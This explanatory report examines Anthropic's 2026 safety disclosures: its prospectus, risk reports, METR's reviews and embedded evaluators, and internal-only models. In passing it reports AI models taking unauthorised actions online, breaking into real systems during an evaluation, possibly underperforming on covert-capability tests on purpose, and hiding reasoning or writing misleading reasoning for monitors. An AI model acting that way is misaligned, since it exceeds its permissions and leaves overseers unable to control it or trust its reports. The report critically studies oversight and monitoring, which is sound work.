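None of the four laws requires interpretability evidence. A developer could satisfy all of them with black-box tests, so the white-box sections of Anthropic's system cards are voluntary. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. That access could in principle allow officials to study the model's activations, but it doesn't oblige a company to study them.

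### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could replace the American laws with weaker ones or eliminate them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't itself repeal them.

Anthropic's own position has been less clear. In a policy framework, the company argues that Congress should override state law only narrowly, and only if it passes rules at least as strong as the strongest that the company proposes. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Calvin said the bill's wording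 seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments.

The dispute is about how strong the draft's federal rules were. If they were as strong as Anthropic's framework requires, the draft was consistent with the company's published position. Congress had not overridden SB 53 or AB 2013 when the draft leaked, so both laws still applied.

### What investors learned from the prospectus

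A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus is meant to tell investors about anything that could significantly affect the value of the shares, but no SEC rule specifically requires it to state the size of an AI model. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing, known as an S-1, on 26 October. The November sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

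Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly presents misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The company commits to embedded evaluators but makes clear that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. It also tells investors that its business depends on "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Investors would want to know about either, so his criticism concerns the prospectus's completeness as well as its tone.

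The prospectus discloses much more about Anthropic's finances than the company's other documents disclose about its models. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that these commitments include $161 billion in five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, a chip company. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much computing went into any one model.

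Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI disclosure, say the filing leaves out two kinds of information that investors need. One concerns Anthropic's dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, and it also buys computing power from them. But as of the amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic had not disclosed how much it pays each company or how much it earns through each. It also hadn't filed its computing contracts with them, although SEC rules require a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends. Filing them might not reveal everything, because companies can black out terms that are confidential and not important to investors.

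The other omission is the number of tokens Claude processes for customers, along with the revenue and cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with the oil industry, where producers must report their output, average price and average cost. They also want to know how much of its contracted computing capacity Anthropic is using. Anthropic usually commits to capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs are largely fixed and its profits depend on selling enough tokens at a high enough price. In the third quarter of 2026, its computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

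Cost per token, for example, matters to both investors and rivals. A larger model generally costs more to run, so a rival who knew the cost for one model could better estimate its size. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing an average across all its models, which would still help investors judge whether the business was becoming more efficient.

Some people also accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the first filing. Mowshowitz thought the company hadn't had time to prepare them and correctly predicted that they would appear in the next amendment.

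### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Risk reports cover safety in more depth than the prospectus. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first, published as practice for obligations the company might later adopt, along with an internal review and an external one by METR. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, using information up to 15 July.

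Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the definition given in the misalignment section. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. As an example of how someone might reach that understanding, Anthropic gives powerful interpretability tools "that may not currently exist", which shows how much it hopes for from interpretability. The company therefore can't check directly whether its models contain such computations, and has to argue from indirect evidence.

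The argument starts by dividing the risk into three parts:

risk = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

The first part covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The second covers severe misalignment that it has missed even though it appears in many kinds of situations, and the third covers severe misalignment that it has missed because it appears only in certain situations. In each part, p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

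Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true but doubts that it is useful, because nobody can measure most of these quantities. It does show why the quality of monitoring matters so much. If monitoring and other safeguards prevent 90% of the harm in one part, u is 0.1. If they prevent only 70%, u is 0.3 and that part of the risk is three times as large. (These percentages are invented.)

Much of the case depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without writing it down or disguising their actions. Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly on tests of these capabilities. A model that recognised the tests could do badly on purpose, although Mowshowitz takes some reassurance on this point from natural language autoencoder readings. Anthropic accepts that if the claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. The evidence may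 also soon be out of date, because Mythos 5.2 is already much better at reasoning without written steps.

Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points out that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three incidents. He adds that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Still, he is grateful for the report because it contained alarming information Anthropic could have withheld. He considers it moderately good news, assuming the company didn't leave out the worst.

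### What METR concluded, and what the public couldn't see

In a May 2026 review, METR, an outside reviewer, found errors in the February risk report's section on automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

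Its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), similarly agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. The reviewers' main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

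This is much weaker support than the word "low" suggests. If the models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, the conclusion holds only until they gain those abilities. Anthropic's business depends on making models more capable. A finding that the safeguards worked would have been more useful for judging the next model.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would not have learned this from the redactions. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since showing misbehaviour that a monitor missed could teach someone how to evade the monitor.

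Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they checked Anthropic's argument but not its underlying data or its models' activations. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

No one else was required to commission a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose four of its seven directors, can request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for this report.

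### Evaluators inside the company

METR has since gained much closer access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that this had begun. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

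Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

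METR soon had to use that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

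That last point makes the redactions a problem for readers. They lose little by trusting a competent reviewer's summary when the evidence clearly supports one conclusion, but they need the evidence to form their own view when experts could reasonably read it in different ways. The redactions may be so extensive partly because a rival would want to copy a method that speeds up AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could go rogue. METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

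The deeper access led METR to disagree with Anthropic on a significant point. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August report treated "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as the point at which self-improving AI might become a concern. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

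Critics disagree about whether this arrangement is a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its employees had to meet the independence standards for financial auditors. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

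These are good reasons to want a regulator with legal powers, but METR, despite lacking formal independence, has published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a different concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for evaluators to just verify companies' claims, which are often too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies can copy good practices, outside scientists can reach their own conclusions, and everyone can tell which evaluators are competent. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

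### Government testers

Government institutes have a stronger claim to independence, since Anthropic doesn't choose their staff or funding. Anthropic signed an agreement in August 2024 that gave the American institute access to its models before and after release, and it also works with the UK AI Security Institute. Both arrangements are voluntary, and the public learns about the institutes' findings mostly through short passages in Anthropic's system cards.

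The British institute has also published its own findings. When Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's cybersecurity testing, the institute published a report on the incident, and Anthropic later linked to that report in its own account.

### Models that Anthropic keeps for itself

Outside review matters most for models that the public can't use, because customers and independent researchers can't even run black-box tests on them. The August risk report revealed two such models. Anthropic described Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and didn't expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable, and SiliconANGLE reports that staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate engineering. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

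Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use only. Mowshowitz suggests it might be too specialised for customers, too dangerous to release, or too helpful to rivals. Outsiders can't tell which reason is right without more information, and the reasons have very different implications for safety.

Three months later, the gap between public and internal models seemed to have grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.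 According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

The article is weak evidence about any particular version of Claude because its sources were anonymous and most of these claims don't separate the two companies' models. Anthropic didn't deny the article's overall account. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

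Few disclosure rules cover models used inside the company. The EU's duties mainly apply to models on the European market. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but companies send the risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Anthropic publishes its risk reports, but they can be months behind. A model that staff began using on 16 July 2026 would have missed the cutoff for the August report by a day. If the next report took six months, the public might not read about the model until February 2027.

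People outside Anthropic know these models mostly by their output. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof shows how capable the model was at mathematics, but mathematicians can check every line without learning how Anthropic controls the model.
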